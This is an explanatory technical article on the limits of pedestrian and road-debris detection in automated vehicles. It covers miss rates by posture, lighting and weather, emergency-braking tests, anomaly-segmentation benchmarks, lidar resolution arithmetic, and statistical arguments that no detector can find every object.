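| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
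| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same point visible | 4.7 |

People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so the detectors do worse on some of the people most likely to enter the car's path. People with their legs together are often standing still, for example at a crossing.

When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the tests on only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, every posture gap kept the same direction and the averages changed by less than 1.5 points, so size in the image doesn't explain the gaps. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the elbow result either, at least if the training data resembled the test data, in which straight elbows were three times as common as bent ones. Further training on pedestrian images did change the gaps for YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector. The extra misses for people with a hidden left ankle fell from 33 points to 21, but the gap between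 people seen from the side and from behind grew from 4 points to 8.

The elbow result is also the closest thing to a measurement for people carrying or pushing something. Detectors missed people with bent elbows less often than people with straight arms, and bent elbows are common among people holding phones, carrying bags or pushing carts. The result is only a proxy, because the researchers didn't label what anyone was holding. A large box that covers the carrier's legs could easily make detectors miss that person more often.

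Hidden legs were the biggest problem, and a parked car hides that part of a person. Someone whose ankles are hidden usually has hidden knees too, so the figures for different joints can't be added together or credited to a single joint. Lidar detectors also miss more when something blocks the view. On nuScenes, CenterPoint's average recall is 96.2% for objects that are at least 80% visible and 84.1% for objects that are at most 40% visible, so its miss rate is about four times as high for the mostly hidden objects (15.9% against 3.8%). These recall figures cover all kinds of objects and, like CenterPoint's recall for pedestrians, probably overstate what a car would notice.

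All of these gaps depend on the confidence threshold. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted every box, Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of pedestrians and ALFNet missed 7.2%. At a threshold of 0.75, the two detectors missed 10.8% and 60.6%. Most of the gaps also grew at the higher threshold, because people who are hard to detect tend to get low scores even when a detector finds them.

### Wheelchair users and people on the ground

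There is much less evidence about people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes, because most driving datasets label them simply as pedestrians. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes two earlier datasets that label them separately, one with more than 17,000 images, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals, and another with 5,819. *PMMA* (2026) adds more than 28,000 images, sorts people with mobility aids into nine categories and tests seven detectors on them. Testers can use such data to measure how often a detector misses wheelchair users. To compare that rate with the rate for people on foot, they would also have to match the two groups for distance and visibility, since a seated person is shorter and more easily hidden by a parked car.

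People lying or crouching are harder still to study. The dataset in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) includes people falling and lying down, but the researchers recorded it in orchards for farm vehicles and used a mannequin for safety. When the mannequin lay on the ground, grass and weeds hid much of it, and its bounding box was wider than it was tall. Detectors trained mostly on upright people could therefore miss it both because it was partly hidden and because its shape was unfamiliar.

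The large studies of pedestrian detectors leave out many of these people. Li and colleagues labelled only images containing pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a minimum height of 60 pixels. Someone lying in the road has to be very close to the camera to be that tall in the image. The average miss rates are therefore for people who are fairly easy to see, and are almost no guide to how often detectors miss a person who has collapsed in the road.

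### Darkness and rain

Li and colleagues also compared miss rates by lighting and weather, averaged over the eight detectors.

| Condition | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| Dry | 17.9% | 39.2% |
| Rain | 29.1% | 50.6% |

The average combines two groups of detectors with very different results. The four general-purpose detectors missed about 8% of adults by day and 13% at night, while the four built specially for pedestrians missed 29% by day and 63% at night. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that the versions they used of three of the specialised detectors were trained on CityPersons, which contains only daytime images. If Li and colleagues used the same versions, which seems likely, much of the night-time effect comes from a lack of night images in training, which developers can fix by collecting more. The smaller increase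 for the general-purpose detectors may better indicate how much harder darkness makes the task.

The rain figures are less certain because only 277 of the images show rain. The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 such children. Contrast had no consistent effect. Children were about 18 to 21 percentage points more likely to be missed than adults at every level of contrast, so low contrast doesn't seem to explain the age gap. However, Li and colleagues measured contrast over the whole image, and a dark coat against a dark hedge can be nearly invisible in an image that also contains bright headlights.

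### How far away can a detector reliably find someone?

A miss rate averages over people at all distances, but a car needs to find people while it can still stop. *Perception Characteristics Distance*, a paper presented at CVPR in 2026, proposes a measure in metres. It gives each detection a quality score, which is the detector's confidence multiplied by the overlap between its box and the labelled one. A tester then chooses a minimum quality q and a minimum probability p. The perception characteristics distance (PCD) is the farthest distance at which the detector still reaches that quality with that probability:

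PCD = the largest d for which P(quality at distance d ≥ q) ≥ p

If q is 0.5 and p is 0.8, a PCD of 40 metres would mean that the detector produces a box with a quality of at least 0.5 80% of the time at 40 metres. Scores can also become more erratic at some distances, so the researchers look for the points where the variance changes. They average the PCD over a range of q and p values to get a single figure.

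The researchers tested the measure on a track in Virginia where towers produced 20 or 40 millimetres of rain an hour. A car with a camera drove towards a red sedan and a pedestrian dummy, both in the adjacent lane. The table shows results averaged across five object detectors.

| Condition | Average PCD, pedestrian | Average PCD, car |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 22 m | 80 m |
| Rain, daylight | 19 m | 61 m |
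| Rain, night | 12 m | 23 m |
| Rain, night, streetlights | 7 m | 29 m |

In rain without streetlights, darkness cut the detection distance for the pedestrian by more than a third and for the car by more than half. Rain in daylight had a smaller effect, and one detector, GLIP, did better with the pedestrian in rain than in clear weather. Measuring in metres is useful because the pedestrian was 153 metres away on average in the daylight rain images and 108 metres away in the clear-weather images. Comparing only recall would have made misses caused by the extra distance look like an effect of rain.

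Oddly, streetlights shortened the detection distance for the pedestrian with all five detectors, although they lengthened it for the car with four of them. The pedestrian was a dummy, and the plastic poncho that kept it dry produced a halo that made it easier to see. Streetlights may have weakened that effect, but a test with one dummy can't confirm this. The distances are averages over strict and lenient requirements, so 12 metres is not the point at which a car would first detect someone. They are most useful for comparing detectors and conditions.

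Standard training treats a miss at 10 metres and a miss at 100 metres as equally bad. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, changed this by giving each pedestrian a criticality κ between 0 and 1, based on how soon a collision could happen and how close the person is. The penalty during training becomes

−α (1 − p)^(2 − κ) log p

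where p is the probability the detector gives to the correct class and α is a constant. With κ = 0 this is the usual penalty. With κ = 1 it is twice as large for a pedestrian the detector scores at 0.5, but only about 11% larger for one it scores at 0.1. The change therefore puts most of its extra weight on people the detector has partly recognised. Lyssenko and colleagues report fewer misses in the danger zone for two camera detectors on nuScenes, without worse results elsewhere.

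### Tests of automatic emergency braking

Many ordinary cars have pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes if the driver is about to hit someone. These systems usually rely on one or two cameras, a radar, or both. Robotaxis typically add lidar, which supplies its own light, and have no driver to fall back on, so AEB tests can't give a miss rate for them. The tests also measure the whole system, so a collision may mean that the car detected the dummy, but with too little confidence to trigger braking. However, the tests let researchers change one thing at a time on cars that people drive.

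The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, studied nearly 1,500 real crashes. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without it. The system cut the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% in artificially lit areas, but made no difference at night on unlit roads. IIHS then tested eight small SUVs on a dark track, and most did worse than in daylight. The only one that used radar alone did equally well in the dark, but it had been the worst of the eight in daylight.

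Reflective clothing is meant to make people easier to see, but it can make pedestrian crash prevention systems work less well. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which three 2023 models drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing in the dark. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. The table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed on average with low beams. Lux is a unit of illumination, and US federal guidance recommends 20 lux at a crosswalk.

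| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The reflective strips were on the dummy's limbs and joints, in a pattern like the one on road workers' clothing, and neither car slowed for the dummy. Its size and path stayed the same and nothing blocked the view, so the clothing must have made the difference. Low contrast probably wasn't the cause, because the strips shine brightly in headlights. The systems may not have been trained to recognize a moving pattern of bright strips as a person, or the glare may have interfered with the cameras. IIHS says the cause isn't clear. The dummies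 in its standard test wear black shirts and blue pants, so a car can earn a good rating without being tested on reflective clothing.

More recent cars may do better at night. According to AASHTO Journal, a news service for US state highway officials, tests by the motoring organisation AAA found that pedestrian automatic emergency braking avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. The effects of high-visibility clothing in these tests also varied, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

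Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, is due to require automatic emergency braking for pedestrians on nearly all new US cars and light trucks. Cars must be able to brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph and avoid hitting pedestrian dummies in set tests in both daylight and darkness. The standard as issued gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The carmakers' main US trade group challenged it in court in January 2025, so the deadline depends on that case and on any changes NHTSA makes.

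## Can a vehicle detect an object it was never trained to name?

Debris can be a ladder, a mattress or a strip of tyre, so no list of classes can cover it. Even on nuScenes, which labels debris, the best method scores only 11 AP for it. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year from 2011 to 2014. These figures are more than a decade old and describe human drivers.

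Engineers have several ways to detect an object without naming it. These methods work fairly well for large objects nearby but much less well for small ones at the distance where a car on a highway would have to start braking.

### Ordinary detectors and strange objects

A detector with no class for dogs may still report a dog as a pedestrian, which would be enough to make the car brake. In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (not the Li and colleagues who compared children with adults) tested how often this happens. They searched more than a million driving scenes from Germany, Singapore and China for objects unfamiliar to a standard detector that were in the car's path or about to enter it. They kept 1,500 images containing 5,937 such objects in 34 classes, including strollers, debris, dogs and wheelchairs. Most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, and some classes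 have only a few examples.

The researchers counted an object as found whatever class the detector reported. At the usual 50% overlap, the best detector found 25.2% of the objects. The paper's main measure, average recall, also applies stricter overlap requirements, and the best score on it was 12.8%. The detector with that score reached 40.4% on ordinary images from the dataset it was trained on. ORE, a detector designed to report unfamiliar things as "unknown", found 7.6% of the objects from unfamiliar classes at 50% overlap.

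Some of the drop comes from unfamiliar streets and cameras, since the detectors also did worse on the people and vehicles in CODA. These detectors all date from 2021 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But the result shows that a detector trained on a fixed list of objects doesn't reliably give strange objects a wrong but useful name. In training, anything without a label counts as background, so the detector learns to ignore it.

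### Marking what the model cannot explain

Anomaly segmentation starts with a network that assigns every pixel in an image to a known class, such as road, car or building. For each pixel, the network gives a probability for every class. The simplest anomaly score is

anomaly score = 1 − (the highest class probability)

If the network gives a pixel on asphalt a 97% probability of being road, the pixel's score is 0.03. If it gives a pixel on a mattress 40% for wall, 35% for car and 25% for road, the score is 0.60. The software marks every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold.

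The method fails when the network gives a high probability to the wrong class. If it gives the mattress a 95% probability of being a wall, the score is only 0.05 and the mattress goes unmarked. Chan, Lis and colleagues note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) that networks tend to be overconfident about objects they have never encountered. Many researchers therefore paste objects from other photographs into street scenes and train the network to give those objects high scores.

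Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that because pasted objects have unfamiliar textures, a network trained on them may learn to look for odd textures. It may then ignore a trash bin or traffic cone in the middle of the lane, because many of its training images show these objects at the roadside. Mu and colleagues instead cut objects out of street scenes and pasted them onto the road in the same scenes, which produced more than 6,000 training images with familiar textures in the wrong places. Adding these images raised average precision on one test set from 92.1 to 94.1.

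### The test sets and the best results

Researchers made Lost and Found, an early test set, by placing small objects on German streets and filming them from a car. It also labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although the standard training images contain both. Fishyscapes corrects this in a selection of 275 test images and adds 1,000 more with pasted-in objects.

SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues' benchmark, has two parts. The anomaly track contains 100 web images of things like animals and unusual vehicles, which cover between 0.5% and 40% of the picture. The obstacle track is closer to the debris problem, with 327 images of objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps lying on the road, and scoring is limited to the road area. Another 85 images taken at night or in extreme weather are kept apart from the main results.

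The two standard measures are AP, which here counts pixels instead of boxes, and the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). To find FPR95, testers lower the threshold until the method marks 95% of anomalous pixels, then measure the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly marks. The table gives AP followed by FPR95, as compiled by Mu and colleagues.

| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
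|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 / 40.8% | 5.0 / 12.7% | – |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 / 2.0% | 93.2 / 0.2% | 74.8 / 2.7% |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.9 / 4.9% | 95.3 / 0.07% | – |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6 / 4.7% | 94.4 / 0.1% | – |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 / 7.7% | 94.5 / 0.05% | – |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 / 54.3% | 88.9 / 0.3% | 93.6 / 0.5% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 / 2.5% | 90.6 / 0.07% | 77.8 / 11.6% |

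Progress since 2022 has been very fast, but no method leads on every test set, and a carmaker can't know in advance which test set the next strange object will resemble. PixOOD is by far the best on Lost and Found, yet on the anomaly track it wrongly marks more than half of the ordinary pixels when set to find 95% of the anomalous ones. LARAD leads on the anomaly track but has the highest, and therefore worst, FPR95 of the three methods with a result on Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD relies on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

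Processing speed is also a constraint. LARAD processes about 14 frames per second on a powerful desktop graphics card, while the other methods that Mu and colleagues list process 3 to 5, though on different hardware. A car at 65 mph travels about 2 metres in the time LARAD takes to process one frame, and 5 to 11 metres in the time the other methods take.

### What 95% recall can hide

Even an FPR95 of 0.07% would mean about 2,300 wrongly marked pixels in an 8-megapixel image, if road filled about 39% of it, as it does on the obstacle track. Those pixels might form a thin fringe around real obstacles, which would do no harm, or a patch on empty road large enough to make the car brake. FPR95 would be the same in either case. The benchmark also has no images of obstacle-free road, where nearly all real driving takes place.

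The unmarked 5% is a bigger concern. Suppose a test set contains one nearby tree stump that covers 10,000 pixels and 20 distant objects that cover 25 pixels each. A method that marks only the whole stump finds 95% of the anomalous pixels but misses 20 of the 21 objects. On a real road, the missing 5% could be the edges of objects the car has already found, or every object still far enough away to avoid.

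For this reason, Chan and colleagues also score whole objects. They count an object as found if the marked area overlaps it by more than a set amount, then combine the counts into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

Pixel-level and object-level scores can differ widely. Mask2Anomaly, a method from 2023, has a pixel AP of 93.3 and an FPR95 of 0.2% on the obstacle track. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an object-level F1 of 69.8 for Mask2Anomaly on the same track. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the method would miss about 30% of the obstacles, and about 30% of its detections would be wrong. Some of those misses are objects that the method marked too loosely or only in part, and a car might well have stopped for them. Even so, a carmaker would learn much more from the object-level score than from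 the 0.2% FPR95.

### Finding obstacles by shape

Lidar allows a more direct approach, because anything solid that rises above the road reflects the laser, whether or not the software has a name for it. The CODA team used this to find candidate objects for their dataset. Their software first fits a surface to the road and deletes the points on it. It then looks at the line between neighbouring points. If the line runs across the laser beams, the points probably lie on the same surface. If it runs almost along a beam, the depth jumps between the points, and the software assigns them to different objects. Finally, it draws a box around each cluster of points and uses camera images to discard buildings, plants and familiar road users.

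On 309 images from KITTI, this pipeline found 44.9% of the large unfamiliar objects at 50% overlap, while Faster R-CNN, a standard camera detector, found 8.3%. When the required overlap was lowered to 30%, they found 63.9% and 28.8%. This is good evidence that shape helps detect objects a system was not trained to name, though the test measured only recall, not false alarms. False alarms mattered little because the pipeline was built to suggest images for people to check.

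Deleting the road also deletes anything close to it. The CODA researchers count this as an advantage because it removes "insignificant objects" such as tin cans and small branches. Nekrasov and colleagues consider it a serious weakness because the result depends heavily on the settings and many smaller objects disappear with the road.

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid, without needing clusters or object classes. A laser return from a cell raises that probability, and a beam that passes through the cell lowers it. Suppose a return is three times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. Starting from even odds, one return gives a probability of 75%, two give 90% and three give 96%, provided the errors are independent. The car can then avoid any cell whose probability is above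 some threshold. The grid can miss a low object, because beams that pass just above the object go through the same cell and count as evidence that the cell is empty. Newer systems train a network to predict occupied cells from camera images. Because the network learns from recordings, it can still miss unfamiliar shapes.

Anomaly segmentation also works on lidar points, but less well than on images. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 sequences with a 128-beam lidar, nearly all of them staged with objects such as a computer monitor or a chair on the road. A typical object stood less than a metre tall and returned fewer than 50 points on average. When the researchers adapted methods from camera images, the networks tended to classify with high confidence the strange objects as ordinary ones. The recordings include objects up to 150 metres away, but the benchmark scores only those within 50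 metres that return at least five points, and a car at highway speed needs to detect debris from further away.

In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) extend such tests to darkness, rain and snow. Their objects include cardboard boxes, ladders, shopping carts and wooden boards, and 12 of the 33 scenes that contain them were recorded in those conditions. They test systems that use lidar alone and systems that use both lidar and cameras, and conclude that unseen objects "remain a major challenge".

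### Detecting motion without names

A vehicle can also detect a moving object from scene flow, the movement of each lidar point between one sweep and the next. A loose wheel rolling across the road at 5 metres per second moves half a metre in the tenth of a second between sweeps, and its points move together whether or not the software has a class for wheels. Peri (2026) argues in *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception* that for an evasive manoeuvre, estimating an object's motion accurately matters more than categorising it correctly.

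Learned motion also transfers between datasets better than learned object names. The label "bicycle" includes the rider in one dataset but not in another, although riders move the same way in both. *UniFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained scene flow networks on three city datasets together, then tested them on TruckScenes, recorded mainly on highways from a truck. It measured error as a fraction of the distance each object moved.

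In one experiment, the UniFlow team trained a single network to predict both motion and class, then tested it on TruckScenes, a dataset it had never trained on. Its motion error was 0.29, lower than the 0.46 of a network trained on TruckScenes. But it classified only 66% of the points correctly, compared with 95% for the network trained on TruckScenes.

The motion estimates are less accurate at long range and for pedestrians. On Argoverse 2, the error of the team's best network rose from 0.11 within 35 metres to 0.34 beyond 100 metres. On TruckScenes, the same design had an error of 0.10 for cars and 0.51 for pedestrians, so it missed about half of the pedestrians' motion.

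Scene flow can help detect a dog, a loose wheel or falling cargo. It can't pick out a ladder that has come to rest, because the ladder is as still as the road. UniFlow also deletes the ground points first, which risks removing low objects, as in clustering. The networks learn from people's labels of ordinary road users, and the tests cover vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so they don't measure how well the networks follow a tumbling mattress, although the transfer between datasets is a good sign.

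### Describing objects in words

An open-vocabulary detector, such as the OWLv2 model used in FOMO-3D, lets an engineer add a class by typing a description of it. The model converts each region of an image into a list of numbers and does the same for each written description. It learns from captioned pictures to make the two lists similar when the words fit the picture. When it runs, it labels each region with the description whose list is most similar, so it can find a "ladder" without any labelled ladders from driving data.

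Such models can beat detectors that have been given a few labelled examples. Peri reports that GroundingDINO, using only class names, scores 48 AP on a benchmark of everyday photographs, while the best detectors given a few examples score 33. But a class name can mean one thing on the web and another in a driving dataset. "Truck" on the web often means a pickup, while a driving dataset may use it for a semi-trailer. Peri addresses this by giving the model a few example pictures along with the word.

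Someone also has to choose the words, so a typed list still misses some objects, as a list of classes does, though fewer. A vague word like "debris" covers more objects but gives the model less to match. Some researchers therefore use language models of this kind to improve anomaly segmentation. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* reports that adding text descriptions to Mask2Anomaly raised its pixel AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 46.0 to 69.5. On the obstacle track, though, the object-level F1 barely changed, at 70.1.

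*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further and requires no new training. It combines CLIP with a filter based on where the road is, and reaches 75.0 AP on Lost and Found when given descriptions of out-of-place objects. That is well below PixOOD's 93.6 but about level with UNO. A developer could adapt the method by editing the descriptions.

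### A small object on a fast road

All of these methods need the object to show up in the sensor data early enough. Take a car at 65 mph, or about 29 metres per second, that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs

29 × 0.5 + 29² / (2 × 6) ≈ 85 metres

to stop. Now suppose that its lidar beams are 0.2 degrees apart and that a piece of wood 15 cm high and 30 cm wide lies in the lane. At 100 metres, the vertical gap between beams is 100 × tan(0.2°), or about 35 cm, so the wood can lie entirely between two beams. The chance that a beam hits it in a given sweep is about 15/35, or 43%. At 85 metres the chance is about 50%, and only within 43 metres is the gap small enough that one beam must hit it.

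Several sweeps help a great deal. As the car moves forward, each downward-pointing beam crosses the wood's position slightly higher than before. On a flat road, with the lidar 1.8 metres above the ground, the car would travel at most about 10 metres without a beam hitting the wood before the next one reached it. At ten sweeps per second, the car would therefore get a few returns before the 85-metre point. Bumps also shift the beams, which sometimes helps.

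A few returns may not be enough for the car to detect the wood. If the beams are also 0.2 degrees apart horizontally, the wood produces about one point each time a beam crosses it at that range, and a single point just above the road looks much like noise or a slight rise in the surface. The car would have to combine points from several sweeps, and small errors in its estimate of its own movement blur them. On average, it would get five points from a single sweep, the minimum in Nekrasov and colleagues' benchmark, only when the wood was about 27 metres away. To stop within that distance, it could be travelling at no more than about 34 mph (55 km/h).

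A finer lidar, with beams 0.05 degrees apart in both directions, would get about eight points per sweep from the wood at 85 metres. A high beam count doesn't guarantee narrow gaps. A 128-beam lidar that spreads its beams evenly over 45 degrees has gaps of 0.35 degrees, wider than in this example.

Cameras have much finer resolution than most lidars. An 8-megapixel camera, 3,840 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, would show the wood at 85 metres as a patch about 6 pixels high and 13 wide. That is around 80 pixels, while the best anomaly methods might wrongly mark 2,300 in a frame of that size. The camera also has trouble telling a raised object from a stain, a shadow or a patch of new asphalt, and at night it depends on the headlights reaching far enough. Lidar measures height well, but with very few points. Using both is better than using either alone, unless the software discards objects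 that only the camera finds, as the late-fusion method did.

*Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a tool that searches driving recordings for repeated failures. In one example, the tool's results suggest that a model gives too little weight to small, low or ambiguous obstacles, particularly when they are far away or blend into the road. Mobileye gives no miss rate, so the example confirms this kind of failure but gives little indication of how common it is.

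### What a car should drive over

A vehicle that detected everything would also detect things it should drive through. A plastic bag can look like a rock to a system that measures only shape, and steam from a manhole can return enough laser light to look solid. Rain can cause errors in motion estimates. In one TruckScenes recording, a network trained only on that dataset reported movement where there was only rain, an error the UniFlow version avoided. Anomaly methods also produce false alarms. Mu and colleagues show an example in which LARAD marks distant mountains as anomalies.

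The benchmarks don't penalise a method for reporting harmless things. Yan and colleagues label any unfamiliar object on the road or right beside it as an anomaly, including foam blocks and garbage bags. A garbage bag may be empty or full of bricks, so treating it as a hazard is reasonable in a detection test, but a car on a highway also has to determine whether to brake for it.

Filtering out harmless detections reduces needless braking but makes a car miss more solid objects, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a car meets 20 harmless bags or clouds of steam for every solid object, and its class-free detector finds 95% of each. If the car brakes for everything it detects, it brakes needlessly 19 times for each solid object it meets. Adding a classifier that dismisses 90% of the harmless detections, but also 5% of the detected solid objects, cuts needless braking to about 2 times per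 solid object and raises the share of solid objects missed from 5% to almost 10%.

The classifier needs to predict what would happen if the car hit the object, but it doesn't need to identify the object. This prediction is similar to the "damage score" in Waymo's software, and the recall over poles showed that such a score can be wrong even for a common object. An accurate score is harder to produce for a rare object that is 85 metres away and covers 80 pixels.

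The car can reduce the harm from an uncertain detection by slowing down before choosing whether to stop. At 50 mph, the car in the earlier example needs about 53 metres to stop, so slowing to that speed at the first weak sign of an object gives it another 32 metres to gather more sensor data. Drivers behind will tolerate that more often than an emergency stop, but a car that eased off for every bag and shadow would still be slow and irritating to follow.

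## Why can no detector find everything?

Every method described so far misses some objects, and making any of them more sensitive causes more false alarms. This may be because the technology is young, but there is also an argument that no detector can ever find everything on open roads at a usable false-alarm rate.

For any given set of sensors, and any false-alarm rate low enough to drive with, a detector's miss rate per encounter on open roads stays above zero. Without these conditions, the claim is false. A detector that reports an object everywhere in every frame has 100% recall, but a car that acted on its reports would never move. A detector can also find everything in a finite test set. If it misses 3 of 200 strollers, its developers can retrain it until it finds all 200, but a car on open roads keeps encountering new objects that nobody picked in advance.

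Four arguments support the claim that no detector can find everything. Some objects produce the same sensor readings as empty road, and others are hidden and produce no readings. If such objects exist, it follows mathematically that recall has a limit. The other two arguments are empirical. Training data can't include every kind of object, and the roads and the labels keep changing. How much these arguments matter depends on what vehicles encounter on the road.

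### When an object looks like background

A detector's output depends only on its sensor readings. At 85 metres, the piece of wood in the earlier example returned about one lidar point each time a beam crossed it, and a slight rise in the road can do the same. If the two readings are identical, any rule that reports the wood also reports the rise.

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best possible rule for such cases. For each reading, calculate

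likelihood ratio = P(reading if an object is there) / P(reading if nothing is there)

and report an object whenever the ratio exceeds a fixed cut-off. No other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate. A neural network can come close to this rule, but no amount of training will let it do better with the same readings.

Suppose a detector reduces each reading to a single score. On empty stretches of road, the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On stretches with an object, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is still 1. A higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, so the best rule is to report an object whenever the score exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 2, midway between the means, the detector misses 2.3% of objects and raises false alarms on 2.3% of empty stretches. To miss only one object in a million,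 it needs a threshold of −0.75, which is 4.75 standard deviations below the objects' mean. It then raises false alarms on 77% of empty stretches.

A sharper camera or a denser lidar moves the two bell curves farther apart. The table shows the share of empty stretches that cause a false alarm when their means are 4, 6 or 8 standard deviations apart.

| Miss rate | 4 apart | 6 apart | 8 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
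| 1 in 100 | 4.7% | 0.01% | Under 0.0001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 1.1% | 0.0009% |
| 1 in 1 million | 77% | 11% | 0.06% |

Better sensors therefore help a great deal, and so does combining several readings. Averaging n independent readings multiplies the separation by √n, so four would turn a separation of 4 into 8, though readings of the same object are rarely independent.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.06% is high for a detector that makes many decisions. If it scores 1,000 places ten times a second, it raises about six false alarms a second. A tracker can discard those that last only one frame, but some will last longer. At a separation of 10, the same detector would raise a false alarm about once every 20 minutes.

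The false-alarm rate never reaches zero in this example because a normal distribution has no end points. Real scores might have end points, and perfect detection would be possible if the two sets of readings didn't overlap. But a small group of difficult objects is enough to prevent it. Suppose one person in 1,000 produces the same readings as an empty road, perhaps because of a dark coat against a dark hedge at night. The detector reports those people exactly as often as it reports a person on an empty road. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it misses 99% of them, which adds about 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate however well it detects everyone else.

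The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve on a given kind of data. It is zero only when the classes are completely separable, as *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) explains. The Bayes error counts misses and false alarms together, so it can be low while the miss rate is high. In the example with a separation of 4, suppose that only one stretch of road in 1,000 contains an object. The rule with the fewest errors sets the threshold at 3.73 and is wrong on 0.05% of stretches, but it misses 39% of the objects. Empty road is so common that avoiding false alarms reduces total errors more than finding objects does. A developer who wants a safe car has to count a miss as far worse than a false alarm and accept more errors overall.

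### Objects that send no signal

A child behind a parked van doesn't appear in the camera image and reflects no laser light back to the car. The readings are the same whether or not the child is there, so a detector can report the child only by luck. A better camera or lidar on the same car wouldn't help, but a sensor elsewhere, such as on a lamp post, could.

A child who steps out from behind a parked van may come into view too late for a car to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 40 km/h and the child appears half a second before it would reach them. The car is then 5.6 metres away, and it needs about 6 metres to stop even if it brakes at 10 m/s² with no delay. At 20 km/h, the car would be 2.8 metres away and need 1.5 metres to stop, which leaves about 0.2 seconds to react. Slowing down beside parked vans would protect the child better than any improvement to the detector.

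Jiang and colleagues at Waymo call objects "hard" if they are mostly hidden or return few lidar points, and distinguish them from "rare" objects, which more training data helps a network to detect. To find rare objects in recordings, they trained five copies of a detector from different starting points and looked for objects that the copies scored differently. Hard objects also cause such disagreement, so they then discarded any object that was at least 50 metres away or had no more than 200 lidar points. The remaining objects were much more likely to be rare.

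Testers often leave out objects that are hard to detect. Nekrasov and colleagues, for example, excluded objects with fewer than five lidar points. This is fair when comparing detectors, but a miss rate per encounter has to include hard-to-detect objects, such as a child behind a van.

### How often is the next object a new type?

Suppose a company logs 10,000 objects from its cars' recordings and sorts them into types. Traffic cones appear thousands of times, while 400 types appear only once. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate how likely the next object is to be of a type that isn't in the log:

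chance of a new type ≈ (types seen once) / (observations) = 400 / 10,000 = 4%

This works because an object's type is missing from the other 9,999 objects in the log only if that type appeared once. That is true of 400 of the 10,000 objects, so 4% of them would have been new to a log that contained all the others.

The estimate is fairly accurate in absolute terms. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.62/n for n observations, so the typical error for this log is no more than 0.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to estimate a chance of 4%, but far too imprecise to be of use when the chance is one in a million.

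*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no other estimate can fully solve this problem. It constructs pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample, even though the chance of a new type is 40% higher under one than under the other. No method can therefore estimate that chance to within a small percentage of its true value for every distribution. Good and Turing's method does so when the tail is heavy, meaning that rare types together make up a large share of all objects, so a company can measure the unseen share best when it still has a lot to find.

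With a heavy tail, the unseen share also falls slowly. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) covers tails that follow a power law, in which the j-th most common type has a probability proportional to j^(−1/α). Here α is between 0 and 1, and a higher α means a heavier tail. After n observations, the number of types seen once grows roughly as n^α, so the unseen share shrinks only as n^(α−1). The table starts with an unseen share of 4% at 10,000 observations.

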